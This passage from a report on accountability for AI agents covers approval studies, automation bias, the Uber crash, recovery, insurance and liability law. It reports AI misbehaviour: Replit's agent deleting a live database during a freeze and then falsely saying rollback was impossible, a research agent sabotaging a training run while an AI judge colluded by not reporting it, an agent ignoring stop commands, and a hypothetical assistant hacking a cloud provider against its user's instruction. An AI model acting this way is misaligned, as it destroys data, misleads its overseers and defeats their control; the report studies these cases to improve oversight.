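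Reading a prompt carefully may not be enough, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Because the paper examines only reports of problems, its figures don't measure how often approval fails.

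In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group of participants decided on every action. For another group, an AI model had already allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The remaining participants wrote four rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

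| Group | Share of overreaching actions blocked | Share approved when the system asked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 60% | 40% |
| Decided on actions a model referred | 54% | 46% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 40% | 67% |

The rule-writers did worst because they put off most of their decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel that somebody had already checked, but the experiment did not test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

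Yan added some people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Some approvals were also not mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not asked for but few travellers would mind. With that action excluded, the approval rate was still 61% for the rule-writers and 32% for the people who decided on everything. Inside a company, the approver's own tolerance matters less, because the money and data belong to someone else.

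Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Several of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and similar studies that did find bias found much less of it. Choosing reviewers who know the work should therefore help. But many of Salerno's developers still skimmed, even though they were experts doing their own jobs.

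### Asking less often, and checking independently

Section 2.2.2 of IMDA's framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, because people cannot usefully approve everything. These checkpoints include high-stakes decisions, edits to sensitive data, and irreversible or unusual actions.

A company then has to predict where the errors will be. Suppose the retailer sends its reviewer only the riskiest 30 of the 300 proposals. The reviewer now has 15 minutes for each and catches 90% of the errors among them. If those 30 contain two of the day's three errors, the reviewer catches 1.8, as many as before. The checkpoints reduce errors only if the retailer is better than that at picking the proposals that contain them, although they could still save money by catching the most expensive ones.

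Coding agents can avoid many approval requests by working in a sandbox, a sealed environment where mistakes do little harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that this cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The method depends on somebody sealing the sandbox properly, and it is of limited use for refunds, since the agent has to act outside the sandbox to pay the customer.

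IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the approver can be required to write down a reason. Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval. If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA says the system should refuse it. At the retailer, some customers would then wait until morning for a refund, which is usually better than paying 500 customers by mistake.

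IMDA suggests detecting reviewers who approve without thinking by tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. The rejection rate is a weak signal when errors are rare, as the reviewer with 300 proposals shows. The retailer would learn more by planting a few known errors among the proposals and counting how many the reviewer catches.

A second reviewer helps most if they miss different errors from the first. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of errors, adding the second reduces missed errors from 1.2 a day to 0.48, or about one every two days. If both miss the same errors, the number stays at 1.2.

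DeBardeleben therefore proposes that the process that suggests an action should not be its sole approver and auditor. Adding another AI model may not be enough, because models trained on similar data in similar ways share many weaknesses. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the AI model judging the record declined to report it because it shared the objection. DeBardeleben recommends giving the checker different information, a different task or a separate design. For the coffee machines, a few lines of ordinary code counting the days since each parcel last moved would have been a better check than a second copy of the model.

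People can fail this test too. A manager who approves refunds after reading only the agent's own summary depends on the agent to mention its mistakes.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take most of the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

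One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in a confusing situation. They made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had also given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

Office workers can end up in a milder version of this position. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who work with AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The bank staff among them had to explain loan refusals that an automated system had issued, often without knowing the reasons. One said, "So even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it."

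Lee and colleagues call it accountability-authority asymmetry when a worker remains accountable for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved to the system. Their interviews show that workers experience this but do not measure how common it is, and some of the systems were simpler than today's agents. The parallel with Elish is only partial, because the bank staff were explaining decisions rather than taking the blame for an accident.

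### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The system sounded a warning about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for Vasquez to prevent the collision.

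| | What the NTSB found | What prosecutors did |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Her phone distracted her throughout the trip; had she been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it | Charged her with negligent homicide in 2020; she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation |
| Uber | It assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about their growing complacency | Announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal liability |

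The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's failings, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of vehicle testing.

The case fits only part of Elish's description. Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges, although the investigators found serious failings at Uber. But she had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and according to the NTSB, she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road.

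Vasquez's case supports the view that people who neglect a real duty to oversee deserve blame. Her main job was to watch the road, and Uber prohibited using a phone while driving. The NTSB reported that her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers disputed that she was watching it and said she had been checking work messages. Boredom is not a complete excuse for neglecting such a duty, just as it would not excuse a lifeguard for leaving the pool.

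Boredom excuses some lapses, because even conscientious people lose attention when nothing happens for a long time. It is a better excuse for a few seconds of daydreaming than for repeatedly looking at a phone. This also counts against Uber, which could have predicted that its operators' attention would fade. A few months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely looked at recordings from the driver-facing camera. When Uber resumed road tests, it put two people in each car again and monitored their attention.

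Vasquez and Uber were both at fault. Uber was not prosecuted, but that does not clear it, because prosecutors decide whether they can prove a crime, which is a narrower question than who was responsible. Elish's idea is most useful here as a warning not to end an inquiry once a careless operator has been found. The refund case would be a clearer example of her idea if the board blamed the service manager, who did lack the means to prevent the loss.

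### Setting the terms in advance

Automation makes monitoring both duller and harder to do well. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* therefore argues that much of the overseer's work should happen before and after the agent acts. The principal, who delegates the work, sets the agent's terms beforehand, including what it should weigh when no rule settles a case. Afterwards, the principal inspects what the agent did, revises the terms and repeats the process.

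Inspecting an AI agent's decisions together can reveal harm that no single decision would. The professor's agent, for example, had a reasonable ground for each meeting it refused, such as a slot that was taken or a late request, so somebody approving the refusals one at a time might well have approved them all. It became clear only over a week that the refusals fell mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice.

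The paper identifies four ways in which this kind of oversight can fail, and all of them could occur at the retailer.

- **Specification:** the terms are incomplete or wrong for the job. The operations director says nothing about total spending, so nothing in the terms forbids a night of 500 refunds.
- **Translation:** the terms never reach the agent in a usable form. The director writes that a parcel at a depot is not lost, but the software has nowhere to enter such a rule.
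- **Compliance:** the agent has the terms and acts against them. The refund agent had the ten-day rule in its instructions and paid anyway.
- **Inspection:** nobody compares the agent's conduct with the terms. The logs show three similar mistakes in the previous month, and the manager has not read them.

The principal is mainly responsible for specification and inspection failures, and the provider for translation and compliance failures. If inspection fails because the provider's logs leave out what the overseer needs, however, the provider should be responsible.

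In the coffee machine case, this again makes the retailer mainly responsible for the missing limit and the software firm mainly responsible for the unenforced ten-day rule. But if the software firm had warned the retailer that instructions in a prompt are unreliable, and the retailer still relied on the prompt, the retailer would be partly responsible for the compliance failure.

The retailer also divides the principal's work between the director, who writes the terms, and the manager, who does the inspecting. A manager who reads the logs carefully should therefore not be blamed for a limit that only the director could set.

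### Whether this is only an illusion of control

A company could write detailed terms, hold monthly inspections and file the minutes without changing anything. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* admits that its proposal could turn into "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without affecting the agent. The documents might even make matters worse by persuading people that somebody is in control. Yan's participants felt in control whether they blocked 60% of the overreaching actions or 40%, so an overseer's confidence is poor evidence of real oversight.

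The paper argues that its requirements don't prevent the illusion but make it easier to detect. Real terms include reasons that help with difficult cases, while a document written for show tends to be just a list of rules. Real inspection means looking for patterns across many actions, not just signing a monthly form. The principal still has to answer for the harm, because strict moral answerability applies whether or not the paperwork was completed.

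The retailer's board could test the oversight by asking what the last three inspections found and what the director changed as a result. If all three found nothing and led to no changes, either the agent is working very well or nobody is inspecting it properly. Planting a few errors would help to establish which.

The paper advises companies to wait before deploying a high-risk agent if they cannot oversee it effectively with current technology. Waiting will not appeal to a company whose competitors are going ahead, but if it deploys the agent anyway, the person it assigns as overseer will not be able to do the job.

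### When it is fair to hold an overseer responsible

It is fair to blame an overseer for failing to prevent a harm only if they had the information, the time, the competence and the power to stop the agent.

The information has to arrive while it is still useful and show what the agent did and what evidence it relied on. A doctor whom Lee and colleagues interviewed wanted the AI system to flag when poor scan quality might make it less reliable. The service manager would also benefit from a note that a courier's tracking data had changed in an unusual way.

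The company has to give overseers enough time to check properly. It should work out how long a proper check takes, multiply that by the number of checks each day and compare the total with the overseer's working day. If it assigns 25 hours of daily checking to someone who works 7.5, it has chosen to let errors through, and the overseer should not take the blame for that choice.

Competence means knowing the work well enough to recognise a mistake, and the EU AI Act also expects this of people who oversee high-risk systems. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the expertise to judge whether the code is sound. A course on the agent's typical failures would help an experienced refund clerk more than it would help someone who had never handled a refund.

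An overseer's power to stop an agent has to work in practice. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. An overseer also needs to be able to use this power without suffering for it. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that departing from the AI's recommendation "feels like the decision that needs defending". A manager who has to justify every pause, but not letting the agent continue, will probably pause it too rarely.

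An overseer who has all four and ignores the agent deserves blame. When one is missing, the overseer may still have to explain what they did, but most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the role. The overseer should also report the problem, because they may be the only person who knows the checks are not really happening. If the service manager tells the operations director that nobody can stop the agent at night, and the director leaves it running, the director is responsible for that decision.

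## Stopping, undoing and repairing the damage

Stopping the agent is only the first part of recovery. The refund agent runs for half an hour a night, and at a steady pace it would pay out the £95,000 at almost £3,200 a minute. If the retailer had put somebody on call with a working stop button, that person could have saved half the money by stopping the agent after 15 minutes, but the retailer would still have had 250 wrongly refunded customers.

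| Part of recovery | What it involves | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Ending the agent's current run and preventing the next one | Overseer, or an automatic limit |
| Containing | Withdrawing the agent's credentials and pausing systems that act on its output | Deployer |
| Restoring data | Returning records to a correct state | Deployer from its backups, platform provider through rollback |
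| Correcting | Telling people who relied on wrong information | Deployer |
| Compensating | Making good the losses of those harmed | Deployer first, whoever pays in the end |
| Explaining | Telling them what happened and why | A named person at the deployer, with facts from the designers |

### The morning after the refunds

The service manager opens the summary at nine and wants to suspend the next run. ITWeb describes a similar wrong refund and advises companies to walk through such a failure before deployment and decide who investigates, who authorises the remedy and who can suspend the agent. If the manager has to find the operations director, who then has to ring the software firm, the agent may run again that night. Restarting it later also needs care, because if a payment request timed out but still went through, an agent that simply tries again will pay twice.

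Meanwhile, other systems may be acting on the agent's mistake. If the stock system automatically replaces lost goods, it will order another 500 coffee machines unless somebody pauses it.

The retailer can correct its own order records within an hour if the logs show which ones the agent changed. Correcting what customers believe is harder. If an automatic email told them that their parcels were lost, the retailer can send a correction, but a customer may already have bought a replacement coffee machine.

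The money has already left the account, so the retailer has to ask for it back. If 460 of the 500 customers pay again, it recovers £87,400 and loses £7,600, plus staff time. The second charge pushed some customers into an overdraft. The retailer could have written to them first and let each of them choose a payment date. Whoever decided to charge the cards without warning is responsible for that decision, even though the agent created the need to recover the money.

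### What an agent can undo

Restarting the agent would clear the depot notice from its working memory, but it would not reverse any of the refunds. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's accumulated information, which software can always cut back, from its effects on the world, which software can only partly undo.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Somebody must have saved the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The refunds fail the last two conditions, because the retailer needs the customers to return the money and they have already made plans for it.

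Undoing an action can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, someone else edited a file after an agent had. Restoring the saved copy erased the later work in all eight tests. A more selective method removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. The retailer's second charge was like restoring the saved copy, because it corrected the retailer's balance without accounting for what customers had done since.

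Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much an agent may do alone in each class. This report adds the retailer's examples.

| Class | Can anyone undo it? | What the agent may do | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing has changed | Act alone | Read a tracking record |
| Restorable | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify someone | Edit an internal note after saving the old one |
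| Compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Refund a customer who will probably pay again |
| Hard to recover | Only with a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Lock a customer's account |
| Irreversible | No | Never act alone | Tell a customer that a parcel is lost |

A short calculation shows why the difference should affect an agent's freedom. Take again the reviewer with 90 seconds for each proposal, who catches 60% of the 1% that are wrong. At £20 an hour, each check costs 50p. If nobody can recover a wrong payment of £190, the check saves

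0.01 × 0.60 × £190 = £1.14

on average, so it is worth making. But if 92% of wrongly refunded customers pay again, and chasing each one costs £5, an error costs only about £20 and the check saves 12p. The retailer would do better to let the agent issue these refunds alone, with a nightly cap as its agreed budget.

However, reversibility alone cannot determine which actions need approval. Under these classes, an agent would need approval to send a customer a thank-you note, because the note can't be taken back once the customer has read it. The 500 refunds belong to a milder class but did far more harm. Waghmare and Sufi accept that a company has to assess severity separately, and IMDA treats reversibility as one risk factor among several.

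It can also be hard to tell which class an action belongs to. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings cover 536 tools. Of the 203 that can change something, 115 are rated irreversible. But when Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with an AI system's suggestions, only 75 matched, and most of the others were rated harder to undo. Whether an action can be undone also depends on the setting. When the researchers closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a simple form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

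### Preparing to recover

Most of this work has to happen before anything goes wrong. A platform provider can keep test systems separate from live ones and offer rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and rarer still for outside effects such as payments, partly because few systems record which stored information led to which actions. If the refund agent had saved "held at a depot means lost" as a lesson in March, the retailer would need to find every refund since then that relied on it.

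The deployer should keep backups that the agent cannot reach. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* *Parallax* (2026) proposes that software automatically save the current state before any destructive action.

Somebody also has to practise restoring the backups. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that rollback should be a tested procedure rather than an informal instruction to go back to an earlier prompt. Last month's prompt may not work with this month's payment tool, so the company needs to record the tool versions and settings used with each prompt.

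Six cyber security agencies from five countries give similar advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They want companies to test their incident procedures and to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. They also recommend putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

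An article in the Observer recommends that each system have one named person who is accountable for it and has the authority to change it or shut it down. At the retailer, that person would need a deputy at night. The overseer's job is to stop the system as soon as they suspect a problem, since a false alarm only delays some refunds.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI coding agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people build and run software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems, but evidently nothing enforced it.

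The agent then told Lemkin that rollback would not work. According to his posts, quoted by LatestLY, it claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. In fact the rollback worked, and Lemkin used it to recover the data himself. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account. Someone who believed it might have started rebuilding the database by hand, or overwritten the copy that could still be restored. After a failure, organisations should check the backup system to find out what is recoverable rather than rely on the agent that caused the loss.

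Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025), and announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit also separated development databases from live ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that the agent's changes now go to the development copy, and a developer has to move them into the live database.

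Replit now lets customers restore a live database to an earlier moment, within the past 7 days on one plan and 28 days on others, according to its *Data recovery* page. A customer who inspects the agent's work once a month could therefore discover an error too late to restore the database. Even within the time limit, restoring it also erases any good changes made since the error.

### What an agent's apology is worth

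In a long apology, Replit's agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had panicked. Tom's Hardware reported that, when prompted to score the damage, the agent rated it 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe.

The philosopher Nick Smith writes in *I Was Wrong* (2008) that a full apology includes an accurate account of what happened, acceptance of blame by someone in a position to accept it, regret, and redress. The agent's account was inaccurate because the data it described as destroyed was recoverable. Its claim that it "panicked" deserves no more trust than Mythos 5's accounts of its own actions. The redress came from Masad, who could offer a refund and order changes to the product.

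An apology that an agent writes can still be worth something if a person takes responsibility for it. Suppose the refund agent drafts a message telling the overdrawn customers that the retailer is sorry and will pay their bank charges. The customers have a commitment from the retailer if the operations director approves the message, but not if the agent sends it unprompted and nobody at the retailer knows.

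Part of an apology is a promise not to repeat the mistake. The people who order the agent's retraining and test the result keep that promise, because retraining makes a repeat less likely. Retraining does not compensate a customer who is still waiting for a refund of £25 in overdraft charges.

### Reviews that avoid blame

The software firm needs to know what went wrong to retrain the agent usefully, but some of the people who know may be afraid to say. Blameless reviews are meant to solve this problem. In 2012, John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy described how its engineers could explain their mistakes in detail without fear of punishment. In the refund case, one engineer may be the only person who knows how long the ten-day rule went unenforced and why nobody fixed it.

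The six agencies recommend a related method called CAST (Causal Analysis using System Theory) for finding causes in how people, software and procedures interact. It suits the refund case because no single fault would have been enough to cause the loss.

A customer who asks who is responsible learns little if told only that "the process failed". A promise not to blame anyone could also protect a manager who read a warning and ignored it.

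These aims conflict less than they seem to, because having to explain a failure is different from being punished for it. The retailer can promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes that they describe to the review. The operations director can then use the findings to answer customers under the director's own name. The promise should exclude acts such as hiding evidence or knowingly ignoring a warning, and staff should be told these exceptions in advance. If the retailer added an exception after somebody had confessed, staff would tell the next review very little.

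Cooperation is harder to get from another company. The Observer article warns that when several companies' systems pass work along a chain, each company may have a log that proves it was not at fault but doesn't show what happened at the handover. The software firm's engineers could help the retailer's review a great deal, but the firm may not let them speak freely to a customer who is about to ask it for £95,000.

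### Whether an insurer will pay

Insurance could let the retailer compensate customers before that argument ends, but in 2026 it was often unclear whether a policy would cover an agent's mistake.

The refunds would be a difficult case for a cyber policy. Most such policies are written for security events, such as stolen data or an attack on a server, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). No attacker was involved in the refunds, and the agent used a valid key for something the key allowed. The insurer QBE says it still covers losses when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, but this was not one. Some insurers may exclude a costly decision from cyber cover altogether if the agent was working as designed.

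Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all of them use the exclusions yet. Claims Journal found that insurers were mostly clarifying their wording instead. The difference is probably due partly to the type of policy. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard exclusions for general liability policies, which together remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The retailer's mistaken payments are none of these, so the exclusions would make little difference to its £95,000.

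The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, considers cyber policies the most stable source of cover for now. It finds some of the broadest exclusions in policies that protect directors and officers, which could matter if shareholders sued the retailer's board over the refunds. It also warns that a company with several policies can find that none covers a particular loss, because each treats it as a loss for another policy to cover.

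Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the combinations on which insurers had taken a visible position, 52.7% were covered, 27.5% were unclear and 19.7% were excluded. The count relies largely on insurers' public descriptions of their products, so it probably overstates what they would pay for.

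Armilla sells specialist insurance for AI systems. One of its executives told Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) that a commercial property firm had tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to take a special policy instead. Armilla tests a model for weaknesses before insuring it and refuses to cover some uses, such as medical diagnosis.

The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* explains that insurers find the risks of AI agents hard to price partly because the agents' behaviour varies and records of it are limited. A retailer that keeps good logs for its own monitoring should therefore find it easier to support an insurance claim.

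Even with better logs, many customers could suffer the same failure at once. If failures at the software firm's 100 customers are independent, an insurer can expect about one claim every five nights and set its premiums accordingly. But if a model update makes every customer's agent misread depot notices on the same night, and each customer loses £95,000, the claims total £9.5 million. Leung and colleagues regard this as the only really new problem that AI poses for insurers, and none of the products they examined covers losses that build up across companies in this way.

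## What law and contracts make each party answer for

A liability insurer pays only if the company it insures is legally liable. Courts have so far decided little about AI agents, and the best-known ruling concerns a chatbot that could only answer questions.

### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed a flight to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

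Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission", according to the Canadian law firm Lerners. It found the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on another page. The tribunal replied that a customer cannot know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

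Moffatt won in February 2024 for negligent misrepresentation. This required showing that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently gave inaccurate information, and that Moffatt lost money by relying on it. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, the damages were C$650.88, essentially the difference between the two fares.

Neither courts nor the tribunal's own members have to follow the ruling. In a message to other law academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The ruling contains little about how a careful airline would have tested its chatbot, and it leaves open whether a disclaimer would have protected Air Canada. Low (2024), replying to Hedley, points to the tribunal's complaint that Air Canada relied on the terms of its contract without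 producing them.

The ruling's reasoning about the separate entity is more persuasive, because it is hard to see what a higher court could replace it with. If the chatbot is part of the airline's website, the refund agent is part of the retailer's refund system. But the chatbot in Moffatt only supplied information, and a person acted on it. Astris Law's *AI agent liability* points out that the systems in the earlier cases followed scripts or fixed rules, so the law on agents that choose their own steps is still untested.

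### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person or company authorised to act for another, the principal, in dealings with third parties. An estate agent or a purchasing manager can sign a contract that binds the principal. Agents also owe duties to their principals, such as avoiding conflicts of interest. Software cannot owe duties, so the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI and agency law* reaches the same conclusion for the UK.

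Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) argues that treating an AI agent as a tool hurts companies. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who abandoned the job to pursue a project of their own. A company can't use that defence for a tool, because a tool has no projects of its own. The paper is right about the defence, but people are not automatically liable for everything their tools do. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning may not have been negligent, so a claimant still needs a ground for holding the tool's user liable.

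Agency law still matters because people and companies use the software. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has said it may do. It has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe it has authority. Suppose a buyer at the retailer may spend up to £1,000 on packaging and uses an AI agent to place a £3,000 order. The buyer has no actual authority for the order. But if the retailer has paid for several similar orders from the same buyer without complaint, the supplier can argue that the buyer had apparent authority and that the retailer must pay.

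A software supplier can also be an agent in the legal sense. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that a customer might persuade a court that the supplier running its AI purchasing agent was acting as the customer's legal agent. The court would look at the terms the customer accepted and how the customer configured the system. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue the theory that a supplier of AI hiring software was the employer's agent and so could be liable for discrimination.

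A contract made by software can bind the software's user even without agency law. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. It is harder to decide what happens when the software makes an obvious mistake.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whether trades made by software could be undone because of a mistake. A technical fault at Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, led B2C2's trading software to sell Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the trades, arguing that B2C2 must have known they were a mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program, found no knowledge of the mistake, and held the trades binding. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any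 reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen a gross error.

If a retailer's AI purchasing agent agreed to pay £19,000 for a £190 coffee machine, the dissenting judge's test would probably release the retailer from the contract. The majority's test would be hard to apply if the seller also used an AI agent, since that agent's programmer may never have thought about prices. IMDA notes that the dissenting judge's approach would leave traders less certain whether a deal would stand.

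### Alice's midnight booking

Most people an AI agent harms have no contract with its maker. IMDA's working group discussed a hypothetical case to see how the law might treat them.

Alice uses a personal assistant that company Y sells to the public. Y's terms state that the assistant may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for what it does. Alice tells it to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact action. One night she tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her card details are in a document stored with a cloud company, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. The assistant reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks into Z's servers. The attack prolongs the downtime, which costs Z money, and exposes other people's documents. Some of those people become victims of identity theft.

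Z and these other people could sue for negligence. They would have to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation, and a loss that is not too remote.

A duty of care requires more than foreseeable harm. Singapore's courts also consider how close the parties' relationship is, and company Y has no relationship with the people whose documents leaked. If Y owed them a duty, it would owe one to nearly the whole world. But Y intends its product to work at scale and is expected to fix security flaws, which is some reason to hold it responsible to the people those flaws affect.

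**Breach** means falling below the standard of reasonable care. The group started from what each party controlled.

| Party | What reasonable care might have required | Why a breach is hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclosing known weaknesses | It cannot anticipate every use |
| Tool provider | Perhaps blocking websites known to be harmful | The browser tool did exactly what it was built to do |
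| Company Y | Testing for unsafe actions; building in human approval; warning of remaining risks | Nobody has settled how much testing is enough |
| Alice | Telling the agent to ask first; watching it | She did the first, and constant watching would defeat the purpose |
| Cloud company Z | Standard security, perhaps with defences against agents | It took standard measures and may not have expected agents |

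**Causation** would be hard to prove. The agent's written reasoning suggests that it overrode Alice's instruction rather than missing it, so a better-worded instruction might have made no difference. But such reasoning can be unreliable, so the claimants would need experts to separate the effects of the model's training, Y's design and Alice's prompt. Some of the group thought this might be impossible, while others replied that courts already deal with difficult evidence and shared fault.

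**Remoteness** depends on whether the type of harm was foreseeable, and usually not on how the harm came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an unattended manhole and was burned in the explosion. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, so his claim succeeded. Similarly, a company whose trading agent steals from other accounts might be liable because it could foresee financial loss, even if it expected the loss to come from bad trades.

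The group thought that hacking was arguably an abnormal escalation for an assistant that books restaurants. Some members answered that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so unexpected behaviour is foreseeable. That argument goes too far, because it would make every kind of harm foreseeable. But the group met between March and May 2026, before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A developer would now find it much harder to argue that nobody could foresee an agent hacking past an obstacle.

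### Liability without fault

Everyone in Alice's story may have taken reasonable care, in which case negligence law would leave Z and the others with their losses. Strict liability would let them recover without proving fault.

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbouring mine, and the landowner was liable even though he had not been negligent. Some of IMDA's group saw an agent's unexpected behaviour as a similar escape, but others did not want to class AI agents as dangerous things.

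The group also discussed a more modern design. The law could name several parties, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, and let a victim claim from any of them. Those parties would then argue over their shares. The law could also name one party to pay first and then recover the other parties' shares from them. Either way, the victim would not have to wait for experts to reconstruct the agent's behaviour.

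Critics in the group worried that an agent's harm can spread so far that no firm could estimate what it might owe. They also objected that strict liability treats firms that invest in safety the same as firms that do not. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because a firm that causes fewer incidents pays less. If each incident costs £50,000, a careless firm whose agents cause two a year pays £100,000 a year, while a careful firm whose agents cause one every five years pays an average of £10,000 a year. However, the careful firm's precautions do not reduce what it owes when an incident does occur.

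The first objection is a reason to limit strict liability. The group considered capping the amount, applying strict liability only to high-risk uses or sales to consumers, and limiting the number of steps allowed between the agent and the victim. A one-step limit would presumably cover harm to Z but not to the people whose documents Z was storing.

### What the Singapore group agreed, and what it left open

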